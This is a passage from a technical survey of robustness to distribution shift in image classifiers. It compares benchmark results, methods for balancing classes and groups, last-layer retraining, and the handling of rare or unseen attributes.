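Jeon and colleagues built 165 of their 168 pairs of training and test data from five datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and the clothing collection DeepFashion. They chose one label and three attributes from each, then created spurious correlations, low-data drift, unseen data shift, and combinations of these. The test sets contained every combination of attributes equally often. The other three pairs have natural shifts and come from iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images of fMoW.

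They report that a method which improves accuracy under one shift tends to do so under others, even if its designers had only one in mind. They base this on heat maps of the change in accuracy relative to a ResNet-18 and give no correlation between shifts. Their averages by type of method, in percent, help to explain the finding:

| | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
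|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Simple augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Methods against spurious correlations | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Group DRO and a similar method | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Generalising from one training source | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Learning features that stay stable | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

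The conflict with Yang and colleagues seems to come mainly from the choice of methods. Apart from standard training, only group DRO and IRM (which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training source) appear in both comparisons. Neither did well on the created shifts. Group DRO raised accuracy by 0.8 points when trained from scratch and lowered it by 0.3 with pretraining, while IRM lowered it by 2.6 and 1.3. The consistent gains came from simple augmentation, and Mixup was the only form of it that SubpopBench tested.

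Augmentation also raised accuracy when Jeon and colleagues trained on evenly distributed data with no shift. Most of the training sets they created are tiny, with as few as 49 images and at most 1,600, so altered copies of the images are useful whatever the shift. A method that improves a classifier in general will help under every shift, but that doesn't show that it corrects a spurious correlation, a rare attribute or an unseen one.

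The two comparisons also cover different shifts. The created datasets have no separate condition for class imbalance, where the gains in SubpopBench are largest. Their low-data drift is not pure attribute imbalance, because in the example Jeon and colleagues give, red objects are rare and their shapes are also unevenly distributed, which associates colour with shape. A method that reduces reliance on colour could therefore help with both this drift and a spurious correlation, so some carry-over between the two is built into the design.

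Whether these methods help also depends on pretraining. The methods designed against spurious correlations scored an average of 2.3 points above a ResNet-18 when trained from scratch, but 3.7 points below it when started from pretrained weights. One of them, PnD, went from 5.7 points above the baseline to 3.9 below it. SubpopBench used pretrained networks throughout, so it would not have found gains that occur only when training from scratch.

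Jeon and colleagues conclude that natural shifts follow the same trends as created ones, but their table supports this only for pretrained models. In models trained from scratch, augmentation gained 7.4 points on the created shifts but lost 2.7 on the natural ones. With pretraining, it gained 6.7 points on the natural shifts, but this gain may be overstated. The paper says all algorithms used a ResNet-18, yet most of them used about 11,600 MiB of memory on iWildCam, which matches a ResNet-50 and is over three times what a ResNet-18 used. If they did run on a ResNet-50, the gain from augmentation is only 0.5 points. Of the 16 training methods, seven beat a pretrained ResNet-18 on all three natural datasets, but only AutoAugment and ADA also beat a pretrained ResNet-50 on all of them.

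The choice between average and worst-group accuracy explains less of the disagreement between comparisons than one might expect. When a test set is evenly distributed across groups, average accuracy equals the mean of the group accuracies. Yang and colleagues also computed this mean and found that it rises and falls with worst-group accuracy. But on CelebA with known attributes, group weights raised worst-group accuracy by 27.1 points and the mean by only 5.7. An average can therefore make a large improvement in the worst group look small, but it would rarely make a loss look like a gain.

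Group labels probably contribute as well. Under attribute imbalance alone, methods in SubpopBench made real gains only with such labels, so the finding that gains occur only under certain shifts applies mainly to training without attribute labels. Jeon and colleagues do not specify which groups their version of group DRO used, so their results can't show how much the labels matter.

Model selection is a plausible reason that neither paper tests directly. In the created datasets with a spurious correlation, 99% of the training images follow the correlation, and the validation images come from the same distribution. For CelebA, that means about two exceptions among 227 images, 15% of which go to validation. If the split is random, there is about a 72% chance that the validation set contains no exceptions. Such a set can't show whether a model uses the shortcut, which puts methods designed to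 remove shortcuts at a disadvantage. The choice of validation data seems to matter less for unseen attributes. Wiles and colleagues compared validation data from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals and camera locations, and methods ranked similarly either way.

The comparisons also disagree about whether pretraining helps. Wiles and colleagues found that it often failed to help on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, while Jeon and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-50's score by 10.9 points on Camelyon17 and 13.4 on iWildCam. One possible reason is the length of training, which was at most 200,000 steps in the earlier work and 10,000 in the later. A model's starting point matters more when training is shorter.

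Without any training on the task, seven general-purpose vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 82.3% on the created shifts but only 32.2% on the natural ones. Some results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with LLaVA-1.5 scoring between 49.0% and 86.4% on dSprites. After further training on the natural datasets, LLaVA-1.5 reached 91.1% on iWildCam, 72.7% on fMoW and 95.3% on Camelyon17, higher than any conventional method in the comparison.

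### Several shifts at once

A dataset often has more than one shift, so Jeon and colleagues combined shifts by assigning each to a different attribute. In one dSprites training set, squares are red, ellipses are yellow, hearts are blue, and every background is orange or green. At test time, an object's colour no longer indicates its shape, and purple backgrounds also appear.

Jeon and colleagues compared the shifts on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets nearly equal in size to make the comparison fair. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose. For example, low-data drift and unseen data shift were harder together than separately. Spurious correlation was the exception, because adding either of the other two shifts to it barely lowered accuracy. It was also harder alone than the other two combined. They conclude that a particularly hard shift dominates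 the easier ones.

A floor on accuracy could produce the same result. A model that relies entirely on the correlated attribute is right on 99% of the training images, but on a balanced test set it is right on only half with two classes or a third with three. That is no better than guessing, so a second shift has little accuracy left to remove. The order of difficulty also depends on how strong each shift is. If 20% of the training images broke the correlation instead of 1%, spurious correlation might no longer dominate.

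Unseen data shift is also more severe in CelebA than in dSprites. Each CelebA attribute has only two values, so removing one value leaves only the other in training, and half the test images have the removed value. Wiles and colleagues excluded this case from their definition.

The finding doesn't extend to datasets such as Waterbirds, where a spurious correlation and class imbalance compound each other. Jeon and colleagues did not test this combination, or two shifts in the same attribute.

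### Whether benchmarks rank methods alike

If methods differ in which shifts they can handle, benchmarks with different shifts should rank them differently. Bell and colleagues compared the published worst-group accuracies in SubpopBench and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative one between Waterbirds and NICO++. They then proposed three tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

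1. Standard training should fail on some groups. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark should tell methods apart. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. Similar benchmarks should agree. Here similarity means a similar value of K, their measure of difficulty due to spurious correlation. The measure is how fast the correlation between two benchmarks' results falls as their values of K move apart.

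The table omits NICO++, which has no published figure for the third test:

| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
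| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. The result for Animals vs. Plants is reassuring because the researchers designed it to have no usable spurious correlation. ImageNetBG's groups are its classes, so its failure on the first test shows that the classes are about equally difficult, not that models ignore the background.

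The case against MultiNLI is weaker because it depends on differences in K between a text dataset and mostly image datasets, and K is not comparable between text and images. For that reason, Bell and colleagues left out CivilComments, also a text dataset, when they tested choosing methods by similarity.

In that trial, for each of eight datasets, they found the valid benchmark with the closest K and applied the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this with two simpler policies. One always uses group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and the other always uses ReSample, which draws equally from every group and had the best average over the valid benchmarks. Dollar Street, the only new dataset here, consists of household photographs from different world regions. The last row was calculated for this report.

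| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.50 | 72.33 | 71.85 |

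Bell and colleagues report that choosing the method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of the five, NICO++, it tied with ReSample, and on Coloured MNIST and CelebA it beat the next best policy by 0.2 points or less. On MetaShift, the recommended method was 7.7 points worse than ReSample. ReSample also did better on average than choosing by similarity, so the trial is at most weak support for choosing that way. The four methods they found to be accurate and fairly stable across benchmarks were ReSample, CRT, ReWeight and group DRO.

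Bell and colleagues' most striking example of disagreement is DFR, the group-balanced form of last-layer retraining, which ranked first on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. In the main table of Yang and colleagues, DFR ranks first on both, with worst-group accuracies of 89.0% and 38.0%. That table assumes that attributes are unknown, while Bell and colleagues used the appendix tables, in which attributes are known and models are selected by worst-group accuracy on the test set.

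In another experiment in the same appendix, Yang and colleagues ran DFR on NICO++ with 11 combinations of network and pretraining, once with attributes known and once with them unknown. Knowing the attributes lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy in ten cases and left it unchanged in the eleventh. The average fell from 34.0% to 22.5%. For standard training, which uses attributes only to choose a model, the average fell from 38.1% to 35.4%. Model selection can therefore explain only a small part of DFR's drop.

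The likely explanation is that DFR balances groups when attributes are known and classes when they are unknown. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six settings, which makes 360 possible groups. Its validation set has 8,726 images, or about 145 per class but only 24 per group. If DFR refits the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group, it has very little data.

The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is fragile for the same reason. The correlation is +0.39 across the 17 methods in the main table, including standard training, but −0.12 without DFR. Worst-group scores on NICO++ are also imprecise, so this pair of datasets is poor evidence about whether benchmarks agree.

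## Balancing classes, balancing groups and retraining the last layer

Much of the gain in the large comparisons came from balancing the data. A developer can balance either classes or groups, and can do it in three ways:

- Discarding removes random examples of the larger classes or groups before training, until all are as small as the smallest.
- Resampling keeps all the data but draws every class or group equally often, so rare examples come up repeatedly.
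- Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples. To balance classes, the factor is the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.31 for waterbirds and 5.71 for blond people.

Resampling and reweighting have the same effect on the loss on average. (Papers use these names inconsistently, and Idrissi and colleagues call resampling "reweighting". Moving the decision threshold after training is one more way to correct a class offset.)

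The table shows how discarding and resampling change the training counts. The resampling columns give the expected number of draws, rounded, in a pass with as many draws as there are training images.

| Group | Training images | Classes, discarding | Classes, resampling | Groups, discarding | Groups, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 2,280 | 56 | 1,200 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 120 | 56 | 1,200 |
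| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 120 | 56 | 1,200 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 2,280 | 56 | 1,200 |
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 12,550 | 42,100 | 1,387 | 40,700 |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 11,717 | 39,300 | 1,387 | 40,700 |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 22,880 | 76,700 | 1,387 | 40,700 |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 1,387 | 4,650 | 1,387 | 40,700 |

A developer can balance the classes by discarding images or by resampling them. Both methods produce the same group proportions, but they leave different numbers of distinct images. Discarding cuts the number of images of landbirds on water by a factor of 3.31, because landbirds are the common class, but keeps every image of a blond man, because blond people are the rare class.

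Resampling discards no images but repeats some of them often. When it balances groups, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times per pass and each blond man about 29 times, which makes these images easy to memorise.

### How much class balancing achieves alone

Idrissi and colleagues compared class and group balancing, each by discarding and by resampling. For every method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test sets, in percent:

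| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Classes, discarding | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Classes, resampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Groups, discarding | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Groups, resampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

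With resampling, class balancing achieved 70% of the gain from group balancing on CelebA, 58% on CivilComments, 29% on Waterbirds and 20% on MultiNLI, an average of about 44%. These shares are rough because most of the gains are small. On Waterbirds, class balancing gained 0.6 points, less than the spread between runs. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, so the 0.4-point gain from class balancing is presumably chance. Only the 6.2-point gain on CivilComments clearly exceeds the spread.

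The result for CelebA is close to the three quarters found in SubpopBench. However, the total gain here is under 5 points, compared with 32 in SubpopBench, presumably because standard training was carefully tuned here, which left less room for any method to improve on it.

Balancing classes by discarding examples did worse than standard training on three of the four datasets, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that the random selection may remove the few examples of the worst group. That could explain the result on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, where balancing keeps every blond man.

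Group DRO was far ahead on MultiNLI, where discarding examples to balance the groups leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues argue that fully balancing the groups is too severe when the attribute is useful on only a small part of the data.

Resampling also depends more on regularisation than discarding does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with a weak penalty on large weights and no early stopping, group resampling lost 12.0 points on average and group discarding lost 1.5. They explain this by noting that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so drawing some examples more often than others doesn't move it. Discarding can move it by removing some of those nearest examples.

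Experiments in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) partly support the linear result. Training a whole ResNet-50 with group reweighting did not raise worst-group accuracy, but group DRO raised it from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Since group DRO also works by reweighting groups, the linear result can't be the full explanation.

Early stopping makes resampling more like discarding common examples, because a short run draws all the rare examples but only some of the common ones. Idrissi and colleagues say that a CelebA model stopped after three passes was trained on 44% of the common examples. Their formula gives about 44% after one pass and 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

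### Collapse late in training

LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing without early stopping, using standard hyperparameters instead of tuned ones. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under resampling and reweighting collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfit the smallest group in the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from resampling on the same datasets.

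Discarding did not make worst-group accuracy collapse. It was the best method on CelebA, at 74.1%, but reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it removes most of the landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that discarding is risky when the common class contains a small group, which is more specific than the general advice against it.

A mixture of the two methods discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a milder ratio, then resamples so that the classes come up equally often. At a ratio of 2 to 1, Waterbirds keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 when discarding makes the classes equal. The mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for resampling, and a ratio of 3 to 1 gave the best result on CivilComments, 77.6%. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat discarding. Choosing the method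 by worst-class accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

The form of balancing also affects whether larger networks help. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with network size when they used a suitable form of class balancing, and stayed level or fell when they didn't.

Reweighting can also make groups more equal by harming the better-served one. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7–14% of people had the outcome being predicted. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, partly by raising the rate in the group where the outcome was more common. When that group was a minority, its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing. A smaller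 gap is therefore weak evidence of a correction unless each group's error rate is also reported.

### Why retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy

DFR retrains the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how much of the balance is necessary. They held out half of each validation set and compared three ways of retraining with class-balanced training of the whole network on the training and held-out data combined:

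| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

They report that class-balanced retraining achieves 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without balancing. Class-balanced training of the whole network already achieves 85%, so the 94% doesn't mean that retraining recovers 94% of DFR's gain. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points over that baseline, while DFR raised it by 19.8.

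They also trained the network on 95% of a dataset and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since the 5% had the same group imbalance as the 95%.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why retraining the last layer works. Their first hypothesis relied on neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained networks to give all training examples of a class nearly the same features. Each class's average features would mostly reflect its largest group, so the final layer would fit that group. The network had not trained on the held-out examples, so their features would not have collapsed. A new layer fitted to them might then approach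 the widest-margin boundary, which under some conditions also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

To measure collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of features around their class average, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Under full collapse, the value would be zero. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 needs about 150 GiB of memory, so the trace was estimated from random vectors, which takes about 2.3 MiB.

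The evidence went against each step of the hypothesis:

- $\mathcal{NC}_1$ did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.
- A group's smallest margin in the held-out data was a poor guide to its test accuracy. The correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds and near zero on CivilComments, though about 0.5 on CelebA.
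- The retrained layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then tested whether the balance of the held-out data explains the gain. Keeping the classes equal and the amount of data constant, they set the ratio of the smaller to the larger group within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the first stage of training and for retraining. To make the comparison fair, they also included the held-out examples in standard training. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared a network trained on 80% of the data and retrained on the other 20% with one trained on all of it.

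Retraining the last layer clearly beat standard training only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it made the result worse when the held-out data were less balanced. A retrained model had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained entirely on data with the held-out ratio. The classes were equal in size throughout, so class balancing cannot explain these differences. The pattern also held for a small vision transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA.

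The agreement is weaker on some datasets. Hill and colleagues correlated the worst-group accuracies of standard training and retraining across the five ratios, and found an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.8 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Equal groups are therefore a convenient but not always the best target, and Pan and colleagues propose calculating an unequal target for the retraining data instead.

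DFR helps a good deal even when its held-out set is only partly balanced. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar started with a CelebA held-out set of 92 images per group and replaced three quarters of the blond men with blond women, leaving 23 men. They made similar changes to the other datasets. On average, DFR with a quarter of the worst-group data achieved 67% of the gain over standard training that it achieved with full balance.

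### What explains the free lunch

Hill and colleagues repeated the comparison with the datasets' own group proportions, taking the held-out data for Waterbirds from the training set. Without class balancing, retraining the last layer was never clearly better than standard training. With class balancing, it matched the best class-balanced network, even when the first stage had used a form of balancing that collapses. Retraining can apparently repair a badly balanced last layer because the features underneath are still good.

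This explains much of the free lunch. Retraining looked strong on CelebA and CivilComments partly because the baseline was a network trained with class resampling, which collapses on those two datasets. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining reached 73.7%, almost the same as the 74.1% that LaBonte and colleagues later got from simple discarding with a different network.

Hill and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the validation set, which supplied the held-out data in the main comparison. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar also report gains from splitting the training set alone, so the validation set may be only part of the explanation. Retraining also beat every class-balanced network by more than one standard deviation in a few cases on CelebA and CivilComments, but with 16 combinations of balancing methods per dataset, that could easily happen by chance.

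Some methods improve the balance of the held-out data without attribute labels. Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the size of the class, and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary class balancing. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ weighs 30 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. Networks make most of their errors on the small groups, so these weights roughly balance the groups.

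The choice between discarding examples and weighting them also matters when retraining the last layer. According to the theory in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), discarding examples to balance two classes raises the number of features per example, by a factor of about 3.3 if the rare class is 15% of the data. The predicted error is then higher for both classes than with weighting. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, however, DFR on CelebA consistently did better with discarding. They balanced groups instead of classes, so the theory may not cover this case.

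### How a validation set supplies group information

The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Balancing the backgrounds within each class required knowing each image's background. A method that trains on these images benefits from that knowledge, even if it never uses an attribute label.

In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. In the validation set the ratio is 3.5 to 1, entirely because of class imbalance. Balancing the classes in the validation set therefore balances the groups too, which explains why class-balanced retraining and DFR scored almost the same. The smaller imbalance also explains why retraining without balancing beat the whole-network baseline.

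Unlike the Waterbirds validation set, CelebA's is almost as imbalanced as its training set, with 8,276 men who are not blond and 182 who are, a ratio of 45 to 1. Retraining the last layer without balancing reached only 41.9% worst-group accuracy, and using group labels, as DFR does, gave 13.3 points more than class balancing. If a method "without group labels" does well on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, its gain may come mainly from the Waterbirds validation set.

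Model selection is another source of group information. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, standard training lost 15.6 points on average over the four datasets. Group resampling, with attribute labels for all of its training data, had gained only 4.9 points over standard training. Attribute labels were therefore worth about three times as much for choosing a model as for training one. (Worst-class accuracy would probably have recovered part of the loss.)

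### Balancing the wrong groups

Group balancing requires a developer to decide which groups to balance, and the groups with a visible gap in accuracy may not be the right ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes did not help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were distributed differently among men and women.

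Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same structure. In their X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is sex. Pacemaker status matches the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. The two labels are equally common, as are the two sexes and the two pacemaker values, so class imbalance can't affect the results. The test data contain all eight combinations of label, pacemaker status and sex in equal numbers.

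They applied four methods with up to 15 definitions of the groups. The table shows selected results, averaged over the four datasets and over resampling and group DRO. Accuracy here is the lower of the accuracies for the two values of the second attribute, such as the two sexes:

| Groups used in training | Distance from test mix | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.527 | 70.5 |
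| Random | 0.527 | 69.3 |
| Label | 0.527 | 69.6 |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4 |
| Second attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 0.113 | 77.9 |
| All three | 0 | 79.2 |

The distance is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that weighting the chosen groups can achieve. If $p_i$ is the weighted share of each of the eight combinations, the published values equal

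$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_i}.$$

Only balancing by groups that combine the label with the spurious attribute brings the training mix closer to the test mix, and only this kind of balancing raised accuracy substantially. It also helped the disadvantaged sex more than balancing by sex did. The correlation between performance and the distance between the two mixes was between 0.73 and 0.97, but it comes mostly from two clusters of groupings, one at a distance of 0.527 and the other below 0.2. Errors in up to about 10% of the group labels did little harm, and splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference.

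Grouping by the second attribute made results worse than standard training in 10 of 16 combinations of method and dataset. The methods themselves probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and the right groups more than make up for the loss. Balancing by sex didn't change the mix of training data, because the sexes were already equally common, and the result was about the same as with random groups. If one sex were more common, balancing would change the mix, and the outcome could differ.

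### Baselines for a claimed correction

A method meant to correct a spurious correlation should beat class balancing alone. The comparison should include balancing by discarding examples as well as by resampling or reweighting, with early stopping where it helps, because any method looks good against a baseline whose worst-group accuracy has collapsed. DFR passes this test on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy of 87.0% is about 13 points higher than that of either class-balanced retraining or LaBonte and colleagues' discarding.

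Each step that a method adds needs its own control. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed adjusting the last layer on held-out examples where a fully trained network disagrees with an earlier version of itself. This reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 10.2 points above class-balanced retraining. The same procedure with randomly chosen examples reached 80.2%, although that figure varied by 6.4 points between runs. Adjusting the layer instead of refitting it may therefore explain more of the gain than finding the small groups does.

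The other necessary baseline is standard training on the same data with the same balance, including any held-out examples that the method trains on. Kirichenko and colleagues report figures that allow a rough comparison on Waterbirds. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, using validation images in which the background is unrelated to the bird. In a separate experiment on their re-creation of the dataset, standard training reached 73.8% with the usual 95% association and 91.9% when each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Better-balanced data were enough to raise accuracy by about 18 points in both cases, but DFR needed only about 1,200 balanced images and had to retrain only the last layer.

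## Rare attributes and attributes absent from training

Balancing can't supply new examples of a rare attribute value, and if the value is absent there is nothing to reweight.

In the earlier example, night pictures made up 1% of each class. Suppose there are 100 of them among 10,000 pictures. For night and day to count equally, each night picture needs a weight of 50 and each day picture a weight of about 0.5. Statisticians measure how much information weighted examples carry by their effective sample size:

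$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The night pictures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100 whether that weight is 1 or 50. The effective sample size of the whole collection, however, falls from 10,000 to about 396. With only one night picture, it would be 4, and with none, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. On Waterbirds, giving the four groups equal weight cuts the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 652.

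The formula describes averages, and a network can do better than that by applying what it learned from day pictures to night ones. Weights also matter when a model can't fit every group and has to compromise. But as the Waterbirds results showed, a large network can memorise its rare training examples and still fail on new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that this happened often. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 50 changes little. (Group DRO's gain on MultiNLI with attribute labels doesn't contradict this, because negation words there are associated with a label as well as rare.)

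### Test sets that separate rare classes from rare attributes

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* that real datasets are long-tailed in their attributes as well as their classes, meaning that a few values are common and many are rare. They built data to measure the two kinds of imbalance separately. They start from the same three-factor split of a prediction that Yang and colleagues later used.

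ImageNet has no attribute labels, so they used a pretrained network to sort the images of each class into six clusters of similar pictures, which stand in for attribute values. They then made two training sets of about 114,000 images each. In one, the 1,000 classes range from 570 images down to 4, and in the other, every class has 114. Both keep the natural mix of clusters within each class. They also made two test sets. One has equal class sizes and the natural mix of clusters, and the other has ten images from every cluster of every class.

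Pairing the sets isolates each imbalance. The table shows average accuracy in percent for standard training, two class-balancing methods, and Tang and colleagues' own method, invariant feature learning (IFL):

| Classes in training | Clusters in test | What differs from training to test | Standard | CRT | Balanced softmax | IFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Natural mix | Class proportions | 42.5 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
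| Equal | Equal | Attribute proportions | 41.7 | 41.6 | 41.3 | 45.9 |
| Unequal | Equal | Both | 34.8 | 37.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Class balancing gained nothing when only the attribute proportions differed, which is almost inevitable because every class already has 114 images. The first and third rows are more informative because they share a training set. When the test clusters were equalised, standard training lost 7.8 points, CRT 8.3 and balanced softmax 8.7. Class balancing helped on both test sets but did not reduce the loss from rare attributes. It also lowered precision, from 47.9% to 45.3% for CRT in the first row, while IFL raised it to 52.1%.

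IFL first trains a network normally, then treats low confidence in the correct label as a sign that an image has rare attributes. It draws a second version of the training data in which the 20% of images with the lowest confidence in each class make up 80% of that class. Training continues on both versions, with a penalty on the distance between each image's features and the average features of its class. The idea is that features that stay close to the same average in both versions should depend less on the attributes.

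With only the original mix, the penalty lowered accuracy in the second row to 40.0%. Focal loss and Learning from Failure, which both give extra weight to difficult examples, did not help either, scoring 39.6% and 40.1% with their default settings. The combination of the penalty and the two mixes seems to matter, although Tang and colleagues did not test the two mixes with ordinary training and no penalty.

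IFL's 4.2-point gain in the second row did not correct the imbalance, however. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.4% on the most common clusters and from 28.1% to 31.5% on the rarest, so the gap between them grew slightly. IFL appears to have learned better features in general. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because an unusual cluster can also contain harder pictures.

On a second benchmark, built from the photo collection MSCOCO, standard training reached 63.8% when both classes and attributes shifted, but only 50.2% when the classes were already equal and only attributes shifted. Tang and colleagues explain that the score was lower because equalising the classes had shrunk the training set from 144,000 images to 32,000.

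### Unseen kinds of a familiar class

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2021) studied kinds of object that are missing from training. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog" or "bear", and randomly assigned some of the original classes in each to training and the rest to testing. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians.

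ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. WordNet groups some things by function, such as umbrellas and roofs as coverings, so Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by appearance and created four tasks. Living-17, which SubpopBench also uses, has 17 kinds of living thing with four subtypes each. Entity-13 has 13 broad classes, such as "mammal" and "appliance", with 20 subtypes each.

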